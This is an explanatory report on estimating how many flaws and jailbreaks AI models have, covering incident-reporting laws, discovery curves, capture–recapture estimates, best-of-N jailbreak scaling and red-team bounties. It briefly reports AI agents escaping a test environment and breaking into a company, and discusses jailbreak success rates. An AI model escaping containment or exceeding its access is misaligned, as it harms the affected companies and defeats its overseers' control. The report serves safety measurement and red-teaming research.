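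Comparing a rise in reports with the growth in use helps narrow down the reasons for the rise. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious side effects to the US drug regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in use therefore can't explain most of the increase. Riskier drugs or better reporting could, but the prescription figures don't distinguish between the two.

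Measuring the share of failures that users report would separate how often a model fails from how often people report it. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops, comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects per 10,000 daily doses that researchers found by actively following patients. An AI developer could do much the same by checking a random sample of conversations for failures and comparing the failure rate with the rate of user reports.

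Crash data for self-driving cars show why counts should be divided by the amount of use, and why the resulting rates can still be hard to compare. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that self-driving crashes in California increased every year from 2015 to 2019. Companies were also expanding their testing, so the increase alone doesn't show that the cars got worse. Dividing crashes by miles driven is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to compare the result with human drivers, who had about 4.4 crashes per million miles in the United States in 2018. Testing companies must report every collision, while human drivers may leave minor ones unreported. The miles were also driven in different places. About 95% of the self-driving crashes happened in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto, where companies did most of their testing, whereas the human figure covers the whole country.

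### What developers must report

New laws require some reporting, but they cover few incidents and make little public. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine or publish these reports. They also think the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

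California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

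The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but not how much people use the model. So even if the yearly summary gave the number of incidents, nobody could calculate a rate of incidents per use from it. An anonymised summary may also prevent readers from comparing developers.

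New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe both state laws as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they found no requirement in the New York law to make reports public. Santoro's criticism that the new reporting rules count harms without establishing how many opportunities for harm there were also applies to New York. Illinois has since passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

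The reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, has already excluded a prominent case. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider this serious enough to require a report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to carry out the law, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

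Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also starting a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. Ten days later, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and other developers had tens of thousands of such incidents between them. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so many may not be incidents in the sense used here. Still, the known total rose from a handful to tens of thousands within days because of what companies disclosed, not because their models had suddenly become more dangerous.

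McGregor thinks companies keep such records private mainly because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspected the same motive when companies didn't answer jailbreak reports. Governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security weaknesses than reports that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and seeks to create a path to federal reporting.

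Usage figures might be easier to obtain, because a company can publish how many conversations its model handled without admitting any harm. The figures would also help developers of popular models, which look worst when people compare raw counts.

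## How discoveries accumulate as testing continues

Dividing the number of flaws found by the hours spent searching overstated the gap between models A and B, because new flaws turn up more slowly as a search goes on. The size of this error depends on the shape of the discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found against search effort.

The curve is simplest when every flaw is equally easy to find, as in model A, where searchers found 63 of the 100 flaws in 1,000 hours. In the next 1,000 hours they would find 63% of the remaining 37, or about 23, and in the following 1,000 hours about 9. The curve flattens exponentially, and after 5,000 hours less than one flaw would remain on average.

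### When flaws differ in difficulty

Real flaws vary in how easy they are to find. Some jailbreaks turn up within minutes, while others take specialists weeks. Suppose a model has as many flaws with find rates between 0.01 and 0.001 per hour as between 0.001 and 0.0001, and the same number in every further tenfold step down. The density of flaws at find rate θ is then K/θ, where K is a constant that measures how flawed the model is. Each tenfold step contains about 2.3K flaws, so a K of 5 means 11 or 12 flaws per step.

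Most of the flaws that are easiest to find will be gone before release. If the developer's staff search for t₀ hours and repair what they find, a flaw with find rate θ survives with probability e^(−θt₀). The density of flaws with find rate θ at release is therefore K × e^(−θt₀)/θ.

The discovery curve follows in two steps. After t hours of searching by outsiders, a surviving flaw is still unfound with probability e^(−θt), and searchers find it at a rate of θ per hour. Multiplying these by the density gives the rate of new finds from flaws of that difficulty:

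θ × e^(−θt) × K × e^(−θt₀)/θ = K × e^(−θ(t + t₀))

The two θs outside the exponents cancel. Adding up over all find rates gives

new flaws per hour = K/(t + t₀)

and adding up these finds from the start of the search to hour t gives

N = K × ln(1 + t/t₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. While t is much smaller than t₀, new flaws arrive at a nearly steady rate. Later, each tenfold increase in total effort adds about 2.3K flaws, so the curve keeps rising but ever more slowly. If finders report only a share r of their finds, the count gives r × K instead of K.

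The two curves can agree on the past and still disagree about the future:

| Hours of search | Found if there are 40 flaws, all with θ = 0.001 | Found if find rates are spread out (K = 5.8, t₀ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 53 |

Someone who knew only that people had found 40 flaws in 10,000 hours couldn't tell whether any were left.

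Software engineers reached the K/t result long before anyone attacked chatbots. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* traces it to a study of IBM mainframes in the 1980s. For a large system to run 100,000 hours between failures, engineers had to test it for at least that long. Brady, Anderson and Ball offered an explanation in 1999, arguing that after long testing and repair, a program's failure rate is about K/t over a wide range of t. This matches K/(t + t₀) once t is much larger than t₀.

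They also derive the density K/θ, using an argument borrowed from statistical mechanics. Testing has already removed most of the bugs that are easy to find, and the hardest to find almost never show up, so K/θ describes the bugs in between. Anderson used the result mainly to compare open and closed systems.

Part of the result holds for any mixture of flaws. For a single flaw, θ × e^(−θt) never exceeds 0.37/t, whatever the find rate θ. So after t hours of testing, a program that started with 100 flaws can't yield new ones faster than 37/t per hour.

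### Why reports per hour over-correct

Suppose people have reported 40 flaws in model D after 10,000 hours of searching and 25 in model E after 1,000 hours. D looks worse by total count, but E looks about six times as bad by flaws reported per hour (0.025, compared with 0.004 for D).

If find rates are spread out and t₀ is 10 hours for both models, the two models are about equally flawed and both comparisons are wrong. K is 40/ln(1,001), or 5.8, for D and 25/ln(101), or 5.4, for E. If people had searched E for 10,000 hours too, it would have had about 37 reports, close to D's 40. The hourly rate makes E look worse because E's 1,000 hours include the early period when new flaws are easiest to find, while most of D's 10,000 hours came after that period.

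The small remaining difference in K can be explained by chance. Random variation would shift a count of 25 by about five in either direction, which changes E's K by about 1.1.

A bigger worry is t₀, which someone has to estimate:

| t₀ in hours | K for model D | K for model E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 10.4 |

D is somewhat worse than E if t₀ is 1 hour, but E is somewhat worse if t₀ is 100 hours. A record of when testers found each flaw can help determine t₀, which the totals alone can't do. About 14 of D's 40 flaws should have appeared in the first 100 hours if t₀ is 10 hours, but only about six if t₀ is 100 hours. The two models may also have different values of t₀, since some developers test much longer than others before release.

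### Curves fitted to browser vulnerabilities

Vulnerability databases rarely record hours of search, so researchers have mostly fitted discovery curves to calendar time. Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed an S-shaped logistic curve:

N = B/(B × C × e^(−A × B × t) + 1)

Here t is the time since release, B is the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find, and A and C control the curve's speed and starting height. The curve rises slowly while people learn the software, then climbs steadily, then levels off as they lose interest. The slow start fits the honeymoon effect that Clark and colleagues found.

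Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed an effort-based model, which replaces calendar time with months of use summed across all users and applies the exponential curve for equally findable flaws. This improves on counting calendar months, but use is a poor measure of how much people search for flaws. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If use measured search effort, Windows should have become far more reliable than Linux. Anderson inferred that the two systems differed in code quality or in how effectively people tested them.

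In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2012) fitted six curves to vulnerability data from 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. They rejected a curve if its mismatch with the data had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, and called it a good fit if the probability was at least 95%.

| Curve | Good fit | Inconclusive | Rejected |
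|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Logarithmic with a steady start, as in K × ln(1 + t/t₀) | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Exponential | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Straight line | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Anderson's model, K × ln(t) plus a constant | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The logistic curve was rejected least often, though its results were usually inconclusive. Anderson's model fit very poorly because a plain logarithm can't reproduce the early months, when vulnerabilities arrive at a roughly steady rate. Adding t₀ fixes that, and the logarithmic curve then fit about as well as the exponential one. We therefore can't tell from these data whether browser flaws are all equally easy to find or vary widely in difficulty. The data also don't directly test either formula, because they are in months and the formulas describe hours of search.

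Nguyen and Massacci (2013) ran a larger test, of eight curves on 30 browser releases, in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*. They found that the best curve depended on a release's age. A straight line did best in the first year, and the logistic curve did best in the second and third. No curve worked well for older releases, and none could predict two years ahead.

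Reports can arrive at a steady rate even as flaws get harder to find, if more people are looking. The success of the straight line therefore doesn't by itself justify dividing a young AI model's reports by the months since release. If flaws are getting harder to find, dividing by hours of testing would still over-correct.

A flat curve can mislead too. Reports of flaws in Firefox 1.0 rose for about 20 months, stayed nearly level for another 20, and then rose again. Nguyen and Massacci think people lost interest in the old version and later found flaws in newer versions that shared its code.

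### Whether searchers run out of flaws

If finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer of them in a program, long-tested software should be safer than new software of the same quality. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence of this in a US government index of vulnerabilities. The study covered Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, with between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a statistically significant decline in the number found per quarter. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

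Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, publishing and fixing flaws may do more to help attackers than to improve the software. The data were also consistent with a decline. Three of the four programs had downward slopes, and with so few vulnerabilities, even a substantial decline could fail to reach statistical significance.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), assembled better data for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each vulnerability back to the release that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the version released at the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

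Of seven models tried from reliability engineering, only Musa's logarithmic model, which has the same form as K × ln(1 + t/t₀), fitted acceptably. It estimated the rate of reports at 0.051 a day at the start and 0.024 at the end. By the formula K/(t + t₀), these rates imply a t₀ of about 2,400 days, so the rate would take roughly 14 more years to halve if people kept searching as before.

Ozment and Schechter also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities. That figure is hard to interpret because the model's logarithmic curve has no upper limit. They acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Fading interest in the old code could therefore explain some of the decline.

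*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time, although newly written code was not clearly safer. As Shi and colleagues point out, people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases, so part of the fall reflects flaws that have not been found yet.

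The Firefox searches of 2026 show how much such figures can leave out. One of the bugs in Mozilla's sample had been in the browser for 20 years, so it was probably present in every release that Shi and colleagues studied, but nobody had found it by the time of their count.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computation to argue that no general procedure can list every vulnerable state of a program. Such a procedure could also work out in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible. Real computers have finite memory, but a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited and recommends fast patching and systems that can withstand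 attacks.

This is a good argument against declaring a program free of flaws. It is much weaker evidence that any particular program has many, since a program can be impossible to check completely and still have few flaws. It also doesn't show how long the remaining flaws would take to find. If the total number of flaws found follows a logarithmic curve, it grows without limit while the rate of discovery falls. Spring could therefore be right that the supply of flaws is unlimited, even if Ozment and Schechter are right that the rate of discovery declines.

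Finding and fixing flaws barely depletes the supply when a program has a huge number of them and each is very hard to find. Anderson gives the example of a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, so the next attacker still needs about 1,000 hours.

No comparable long-run study exists for AI models. The evidence from software suggests that searching for flaws and repairing them probably makes flaws harder to find, but slowly. A fall in reports is weak evidence of this unless someone has recorded how much effort went into searching.

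### How well jailbreaks fit the assumptions

The formulas assume that finding one flaw doesn't help people find the next. This is often untrue of jailbreaks, because someone who has found a trick can vary it. Anderson describes a similar case in the processors that protect bank customers' PINs. Few outsiders paid attention to them for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A discovery curve can therefore be nearly flat just before it rises steeply.

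Ozment and Schechter reduced this problem by counting closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one. Counting families of jailbreaks instead of variants would have a similar effect, but it wouldn't correct for testers' habits. According to Anderson, a second tester may quickly find more bugs in a program that someone else has tested until it seems very reliable. Ten red teams working a hundred hours each are therefore likely to find more failures than one team working a thousand hours.

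The formulas also apply only to a target that stays the same. An open-weight model's published weights don't change, but a closed model's safeguards may, as happened with Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. Hours spent searching before such a change count only partly towards the total afterwards, so each major version needs its own curve. When Nguyen and Massacci combined data from two versions of Firefox, they found a trend that neither version showed on its own.

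The count of distinct flaws follows the same curve whether or not anyone fixes them, provided that searchers don't count the same flaw twice. But K/t describes a system's failure rate only if its developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. If published jailbreaks keep working, the model doesn't get safer as people find more of them.

Developers' fixes for jailbreaks are also less exact than fixes for most bugs. A new classifier may block a whole family of jailbreaks, including variants that nobody has found, so the curve can flatten faster than the formula predicts. It may also block a technique only most of the time. Anthropic's classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

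The least realistic assumption for AI is that a flaw either works or doesn't. A chatbot's answers vary randomly, so the same prompt can fail 50 times and then succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two rules for deciding whether an attack works. One requires at least one of several attempts to succeed, and the other requires every attempt to succeed. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding all ten times. The same jailbreak could therefore be included in a catalogue that uses the first rule and left out of one that uses the second.

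### Success over repeated attempts

Because outcomes vary, researchers have also plotted the attack success rate against the number of attempts per forbidden request. Earlier work implied that when the success rate is high, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts falls roughly as a power law, k^(−b). If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about half as many requests unbroken. Yet for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

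Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with data from attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests. Each request did follow an exponential curve. The average followed a power law because the requests varied widely in difficulty, and a few very hard ones remained after the easy ones had succeeded. The researchers proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests with a small success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1).

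The mathematics is nearly the same as for the discovery curve, except that requests replace flaws and the success rate per attempt replaces the find rate. As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p, which corresponds to K/θ.

The exception in the data supports this explanation. Attackers jailbroke Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on every request within the permitted number of attempts. Because none of the requests was very hard to jailbreak, the share on which attackers had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

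Schaeffer and colleagues also used the idea for forecasting. They estimated the distribution of success probabilities and calculated the curve from that, instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known answer, this reduced the error in the exponent about tenfold.

Later papers disagree about how the probabilities are spread. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the unbroken share again follows a power law when the number of attempts is large, so a tester could in principle extrapolate from a small number of attempts.

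*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a failed attempt to predict how often forbidden requests would succeed beyond 100 attempts. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely or never did in 100 attempts. No single Beta distribution could describe both groups, and adding a separate group of requests that never succeed didn't reproduce the measured results either. The success rates were still rising at 100 attempts, but the paper draws no conclusion about what would happen after that.

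*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law, and instead describes their spread with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the probabilities form a bell curve. It also disputes an earlier report that success starts to grow exponentially after enough attempts. That change could result from small test sets, because once only the hardest request in a set remains unbroken, the average has to follow that request's own exponential curve.

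These disagreements matter most for forecasts, because distributions that look alike over 100 attempts can differ greatly over a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, modelled only the extreme end of the distribution. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each of a few hundred queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, as extreme-value theory suggests, and extended it to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of queries.

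The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. The forecasts are useful for a developer that wants to know what might happen with a hundred times as many queries. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true if an attacker learns from failures and changes tactics.

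The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of attempts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models in which one model tried to jailbreak the other by imitating human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They derived a curve that predicts the success rate against a given target from the gap in capability.

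If that result holds for newer models, a log of search hours should also record who or what was searching. A strong model may withstand thousands of hours of attacks by weaker models, and then an equally strong one may break it quickly. The discovery curve would flatten and then turn upwards even though the target had not changed, much as Firefox's bug count rose in 2026 when Mozilla gave its search system a stronger model.

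## Estimating the flaws nobody has reported

A discovery curve is hard to use without a log of the hours spent searching, which few public records include. Repeat finds can supply some of the missing information. If people who search separately keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few left of the kind they can find, but if nearly every find is new, there are probably many. Most counts list each flaw only once, so they leave out repeat finds.

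### Overlap between two teams

Suppose two teams test the same model without sharing notes. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists, so together they know of 30. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the model's flaws, its 15 finds imply a total of 60. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total flaws ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

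The general method is called capture–recapture. Spring describes how ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and it breaks down when the teams found no flaws in common. Chapman's version adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 21 × 16 / 6 − 1 = 55. The standard error is about 14, so a 95% interval runs from the 30 known flaws to about 83, which means the two teams may have found anywhere from about a third of the flaws to almost all of them.

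Chapman's formula also gives an answer when the data contain almost no information. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on checking work done with AI, applies it to two reviewers who found 0 and 12 defects. The formula estimates 12 defects in total, which implies that none remain, even though a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other one missed.

Both formulas assume that the teams search independently and that a team is equally likely to find any of the flaws. The table shows what happens when the second assumption fails. The model has 100 flaws, 50 in each of two types, and each team finds 21 on average.

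| How the teams search | Average finds in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both find 21% of each type | 4.4 | 100 |
| Both find 40% of one type and 2% of the other | 8.0 | 55 |
| Each finds 40% of a different type and 2% of the other | 0.8 | 551 |

The estimate is too low when teams use the same methods and find the same easy flaws, and too high when they have different specialities and their findings rarely overlap. Nobody can tell from two lists alone which has happened. People who attack chatbots often read the same forums and papers, so underestimates seem more likely for them. A team of biologists and a team of hackers would probably produce an overestimate.

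Having more people search for flaws helps the estimate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to software tested by crowds of outsiders. It describes versions that allow for bugs that differ in difficulty, testers who differ in skill, or both, but these versions need more data. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), inspections of software documents need at least four inspectors to produce suitable estimates.

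Someone also has to decide which finds are the same flaw. Spring rejects capture–recapture for fuzzing partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from one vulnerability and because the finds aren't independent. Both objections apply to jailbreaks. If a reviewer decided that three more jailbreaks on the first list above were variants of jailbreaks on the second, the overlap would rise from 5 to 8 and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would fall from 60 to 38.

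The model must also stay the same between the two searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) describes a procedure in which one team reviews a program's code, leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, and waits to see whether a second team finds them too. The paper warns that the estimate may be of little use if developers are changing the code quickly. With a closed model, the developer may block the first team's jailbreaks before the second team starts. The teams would then have no finds in common, and the model would seem to have infinitely many flaws.

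### Flaws found only once

When many people search, a more convenient clue is the number of flaws that only one of them has found. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic result in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of finds, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once. Deleting a random find from the record removes its flaw only if that flaw was found exactly once, which has probability f₁/n. The next find should have about the same chance of revealing a new flaw.

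The ecologist Anne Chao's formula uses f₂, the number of flaws found exactly twice, to estimate a minimum for the number nobody has found:

flaws not yet found ≥ about f₁²/(2 × f₂)

Together these can separate two models that look identical in a catalogue:

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws on record | 30 | 30 |
| Finds, including repeats | 60 | 40 |
| Flaws found once | 12 | 22 |
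| Flaws found twice | 8 | 6 |
| Chance that the next find is new | 20% | 55% |
| Estimated minimum not yet found | 9 | 40 |

If all flaws are equally easy to find, Chao's formula gives roughly the right number. If some are much harder to find than others, the number is too low, because the hardest flaws rarely appear among those found once or twice. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't have this problem because it concerns the next find, not the total. It would still work if Spring were right that the supply of flaws is practically unlimited.

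*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to automated software testing. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL generated inputs for libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library, for a week and found no crashes. Böhme therefore counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. Any undiscovered crash would have to be on a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash.

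After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to how often AFL was finding new paths. At 12 hours, it had gone 18 minutes without a new path, although it was still finding them quickly on average. At 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become much rarer. A few weeks without a new jailbreak could be just as misleading.

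The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Böhme's figures imply an estimate of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The formula should give a minimum, but its estimate was about a thousand too high at 12 hours and too low at 24.

One likely reason is that AFL builds new inputs from old ones that revealed something, whereas the formulas assume that every input comes from the same unchanging source. In the same example, Böhme used the first ten minutes of testing to forecast how much of the code AFL would have run after fifteen. The forecast was 71.7%, but the true figure was 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to this adaptive search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the problem adaptive bias, because the chance of finding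 a particular error rises during the search, and proposes estimators that allow for it.

People who write jailbreaks adapt even more, since they build on attempts that almost worked. Just before a breakthrough, most of their finds may be repeats, which would make the Good–Turing estimate low even though many new finds may soon follow.

Testers can also bias the estimate by checking it repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good, because they are likely to stop at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that remains valid however often testers look at it. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit, say 10%. With one choice of stake, the bettor's money grows by 5% after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by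 45% after each session with one. Once the money has grown twentyfold, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, so the bettor can recover from a run of new failures early on.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. An AI judge helped sort the failures into 538 categories. They drew sessions at random and repeated the process 1,000 times. The bound held throughout in 97.3% of the runs, against a target of 95%. But it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind of failure. Ruling out a one-in-a-million catastrophe would take far more testing, and the method counts a catastrophic failure the same as a minor one.

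The method also assumes that test sessions resemble real use. It can still work when testers choose unusual tasks, but only if they know how much more often they picked each task than users would. A developer can estimate this for ordinary customers, but nobody can estimate it for attackers, whose choices depend on what they have already learned about the model.

For ordinary failures, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend f₁/n as a cautious estimate of the chance that a user meets a defect nobody found in testing. The estimate is cautious only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 encounters averaged 29.3%, while the true figure averaged 27.7%. But a developer who relied on a single sample would have underestimated the risk 47%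 of the time.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software companies sometimes receive several reports of the same vulnerability. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched the records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had been disclosed by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found a rate of just under 8%.

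These figures depend on how duplicates are counted. A version of the paper published three months earlier gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. For Chrome, that version relied on labels in the bug database, but many of the reports labeled as duplicates were automatic entries or repeat reports from the same person.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart at the think tank RAND, examined a collection of vulnerabilities that the software's makers didn't know about and measured how many had since become known to others. The share was about 5.7% after one year and 40% after 14 years, the longest period in the data, according to CyberScoop. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the figure for the first 90 days at under 1% and notes that the collection was small and may have been unusual. The RAND study also couldn't detect a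 rediscovery that the second finder kept secret.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Many of the flaws that people report to vendors are easy to find, while a flaw that someone has kept secret for years is likely to be hard for others to find. Timing matters too, since more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure.

In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Ablon and Bogart noted that low rediscovery rates could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are hard to find. The number of flaws found helps to tell these explanations apart. If two teams find 100 flaws each and only one flaw is found by both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 10,000, so flaws are both plentiful and hard to find. If each team finds two flaws and none is found by both, flaws are hard to find, but the total could be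 five or 5,000.

Taken literally, Herr and colleagues' figures imply that most vulnerabilities were still unknown. If every rediscovered flaw had exactly two finders, 1,000 known flaws would include 873 found once and 127 found twice. Chao's formula would then give an estimate of at least 3,000 flaws not yet found. That probably overstates how many more flaws the searchers and methods of the time could have found, because vendors repair flaws after the first report, which prevents some repeat discoveries.

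The longer a jailbreak goes unblocked, the more time other people have to find and report it again. But once someone publishes it, later reporters may have read about it instead of finding it themselves, in which case their reports are not independent. A confidential bounty may therefore provide better data for this kind of estimate than public reports.

Repeat finds can also show whether repairs make a product safer. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard it was to find vulnerabilities in Firefox and Chromium, the code behind Chrome. It concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities had made it harder for attackers to find others. This supports the evidence from OpenBSD that searchers gradually run out of easier flaws to find.

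### What a clean record rules out

When testers find no flaws, there are no overlaps or repeats to estimate from, but the amount of searching still puts an upper limit on how easily flaws can be found. If testers find flaws at an average rate of θ per hour, the chance of finding none in n hours is e^(−θn), which falls to 5% when θn is about 3. So after n hours without a find, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n per hour.

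Anthropic offered a bounty for jailbreaks of a prototype of its safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

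The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using 4,720 hours instead of 3,000 lowers the upper limit on the discovery rate from one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of search to about one per 1,600.

These limits are weaker than "thousands of hours" may suggest. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, a thousand people who each spent ten hours attacking the system would find about ten.

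The count of zero also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Nine reports contained answers to seven or more of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. FAR.AI's rule requires success on more than three quarters of requests, so a jailbreak that worked on eight of the ten questions would count as universal. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the higher-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unprotected model's, partly because the automated grader could give very long answers points for length alone.

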